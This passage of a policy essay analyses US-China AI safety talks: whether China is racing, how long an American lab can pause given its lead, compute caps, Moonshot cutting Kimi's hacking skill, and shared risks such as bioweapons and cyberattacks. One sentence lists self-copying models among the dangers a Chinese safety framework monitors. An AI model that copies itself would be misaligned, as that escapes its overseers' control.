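The organization could help members agree on tests for the systems they deploy, but it is a poor place to negotiate over frontier models, because most of the leading labs are American and the United States has put its effort elsewhere. It runs Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that focuses on chip and mineral supply chains. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, according to Yicai, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed, exclusive groups when asked about an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries.

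### A rival that is not racing

If Beijing cares mainly about putting AI to use, an American lab has less to fear from slowing down. Let B be the value of the extra safety work a delay allows, p the chance that a rival takes the lead in the meantime, and V the cost of losing it. The delay is worthwhile if

B > p × V

If keeping the lead is worth 100 units and the safety work is worth 5, the lab should wait only if the chance of losing the lead by waiting is below 5 percent. If its rival isn't trying to lead, that chance is very small, and Trump's reason for resisting guardrails is much weaker.

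This works only if American officials believe that China isn't racing, and analysts who read the same Chinese documents disagree about whether it is. American labs would also still be racing each other, and a promise from Beijing wouldn't slow OpenAI or Google if Anthropic waited.

Bessent also argued for speed, telling reporters that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. A country can create that problem without racing, by publishing good models that attackers can use.

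A state that isn't racing also has little restraint to offer in a deal. If China promised not to build something it had no plans to build, the United States would be reassured, but China's behaviour wouldn't change. In return, China would probably want chips, or access to American models to defend its networks. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both subjects out of the safety talks, and they quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls model access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

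### A limit on training with a way round it

If wide use builds frontier capability, an agreement that covers only large training runs would miss part of the progress. If both countries stopped pretraining new large models, companies could still do what Cursor did when it turned the finished Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 through further training. They could also keep collecting records from factories and offices that would make the next round of training better.

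American officials would worry that China was catching up by using AI in its factories. Chinese officials would have at least as much reason to worry, because ChatGPT has far more users than any Chinese chatbot and OpenAI could keep learning from them. Each government would see the other side's users as a loophole in any safety agreement.

Negotiators could instead agree to limit what models can do, however they were trained. Both countries might test every strong model for hacking and bioweapons skills before release and hold back those that exceeded a set level. This fits the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. But a lab could still use an untested model internally, perhaps to speed up its own research.

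User data may be less useful for getting around compute limits than it first appears. Even with Cursor's user data, developing Grok 4.5 took tens of thousands of advanced chips. A limit on all the computation used to develop a model, including reinforcement learning, would have covered that project.

### How long a leader can pause

The remaining possibility is that China stays a close follower. The leader can then pause until China catches up.

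On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what its developers intend). By Raschka's count, the American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days on 3 December. If American progress stopped for six weeks while Chinese progress continued, the pause would use up about 45 percent of that lead (42 of 93 days).

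| Estimate of the lead | Length | Share used by a 42-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release day (Raschka) | 64 days | 66% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December (Raschka) | 93 days | 45% |
| Average for open models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months | 17% |
| DeepSeek researchers' forecast if distillation ended | 9 months | 15% |

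The true lead is probably longer than 93 days. Raschka's count uses public models and public scores, and American labs have stronger models that most people can't use. In July, for example, the US government restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Chinese models also do worse on tests their developers cannot see. And the November chip rule had barely begun to affect Chinese labs.

A Chinese lab could keep learning from existing American models during a six-week pause, so the pause would hardly slow it. If the pause lasted nearly as long as the lead, the lab would start to run out of better models to copy, and its progress would slow as it caught up. The last weeks of the lead could therefore take longer to close than simple subtraction would imply. Stolen model weights, however, could erase a lead overnight, so the time Anthropic spends on security also protects its ability to pause.

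Anthropic's delay uses up much less than 45 percent of the American lead, a figure that would apply only if every leading American lab stopped all its work. The 93-day gap is between Kimi and American closed models as a group, and the other American labs did not stop. Anthropic is also continuing research on a smaller scale. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

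Even a complete pause could not be repeated often. One would cut the lead from 93 days to 51, and a second would cut it to 9. A third would put the follower ahead, unless the leader had extended its lead between pauses.

Tighter chip controls could give the leader more time to pause by lengthening the lag. If the lag reached nine months, a six-week pause would use less than a sixth of it. But nothing obliges American companies to spend the extra time on safety, and Beijing can't tell whether Washington is keeping its lead to be careful or to win. Controls that make a pause safer may therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

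A limit on both countries would not use up the American lead, but the two would want different limits. If they capped training at 10^27 FLOP per model, an American lab could use only twice the training compute of Grok 4, while Alibaba could use about 67 times that of Qwen3-Max. China would gain from that limit, and the United States would probably refuse it. If both instead cut training compute by the same percentage, the gap of 33 to 1 would remain, and China would probably refuse. The same problem arose with navies. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 for their battleships, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

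### Interests that do not depend on who leads

Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to use AI to shut down a power grid or make a pathogen. This is true whether China catches up, trails by months or stops caring about the frontier, because the attackers could strike either country with either country's models.

The two governments have more trouble agreeing on a remedy. In May, Bessent described the goal of keeping models away from non-state groups, but nobody can do that once a model's weights are public. MacCarthy and Schonander nevertheless advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict open models. Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry, and the American government itself encourages open models. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest working together on making such models safer after release, which is still an unsolved technical problem.

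Accidents in deployed systems are another shared concern, and this concern grows with adoption. If a country deploys ten times as many agents and each one fails as often as before, it will have ten times as many failures. Some will affect foreign customers, networks or banks. A state focused on adoption therefore has more use for an international channel for reporting incidents than a state that keeps its AI in a few laboratories.

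Coordination on human control over weapons also makes sense whichever answer is right, because a commander who lets software start a war may lose that war however good the software is. The 2024 nuclear statement and the military statement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting both concern human control.

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend "parallel" action, a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. The United States and China would each deal with a short list of risks for its own reasons and tell the other what works. The list covers cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would also put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American AI. The parallel approach is easier to start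 because neither side has to give anything up, but for the same reason it can't produce a pause that neither country would choose alone.

Former American officials say the talks also benefit Washington by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This gives Americans a good reason to attend, but it may also make Chinese officials say less.

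### What Chinese developers and regulators do

Moonshot took one of the clearest safety steps by a Chinese lab in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's failure rate doubled, so Moonshot gave up a real ability.

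But the previous model had scored 33 percent. Without the filtering, Kimi would have gained 57.5 points, and the filtering removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Much of the skill needed for hacking is ordinary programming skill, which a lab can't remove without making the model worse at its main job. Moonshot also published the weights, so anyone with attack material and some chips can try to train the missing ability back in.

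Other Chinese developers have made written safety promises. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and other companies. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published a safety framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves, but such a framework matters only if a lab holds back a model because of it.

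Regulators have more power to stop a release. Developers must already register chatbots offered to the public, though that rule deals mostly with content. The reported plan for a security review of frontier models would go further. Chinese institutions are also working on shared tests. In July, a research academy under the industry ministry invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

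Open weights already help foreign testers. British and American government institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after its release, without needing an agreement with Beijing. Chinese institutes can't test Claude this way because its weights aren't public. If China stops releasing its strongest models abroad, as officials have reportedly discussed, American testers will lose that advantage and each country will depend on what the other chooses to share.

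### Whether fast diffusion gives Beijing a reason to cooperate

Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks China's plan could fail because of scarce venture capital, wasteful competition between local governments, or technical problems. But he considers success the harder scenario, because AI could spread faster than the state can manage the consequences.

Singer worries most about jobs. A student who starts a degree at 18 may find the field transformed by graduation, and a government that promised careers to successful graduates would face a new source of discontent. Universities depend on the gaokao, the national entrance exam, which gives students from poor families a way to move up. Technology companies switched off AI features during the exam in 2025 to prevent cheating. Singer also mentions emotional dependence on AI companions. The government has noticed some of these problems,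 and AI Plus calls for assessing the risks to employment.

Most of these problems give Beijing no reason to negotiate with Washington. An American promise would not help a graduate in Wuhan find work, and China can regulate chatbots for teenagers on its own. The need for growth also discourages negotiation. Lee expects Beijing to write rules for AI agents while speeding up their use, because it sees agents as a chance to leap ahead.

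The stronger link is through experts convened by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Singer reports that they have studied jobs and AI companions, and also the risks that terrorists could misuse open-weight models and that models could help novices make biological weapons. The terrorism and weapons risks cross borders, and they are close to those MacCarthy and Schonander want on the agenda. The Chinese experts identified them while considering AI's effects at home, so Beijing may want to act on them whatever Washington does.

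Rapid diffusion could also give China useful deployment data to share with other countries. Singer suggests that Western governments treat China as a live experiment, since it may be the first to meet some problems of nationwide use. Participants in the international discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised wanted more data on how AI performs in real deployments, but saw obstacles to collecting it. China could share records of how agents fail in its hospitals, factories and government offices. Foreign testers can't get these records by downloading a model, and an American hospital could use them even if Chinese labs never reached the frontier.
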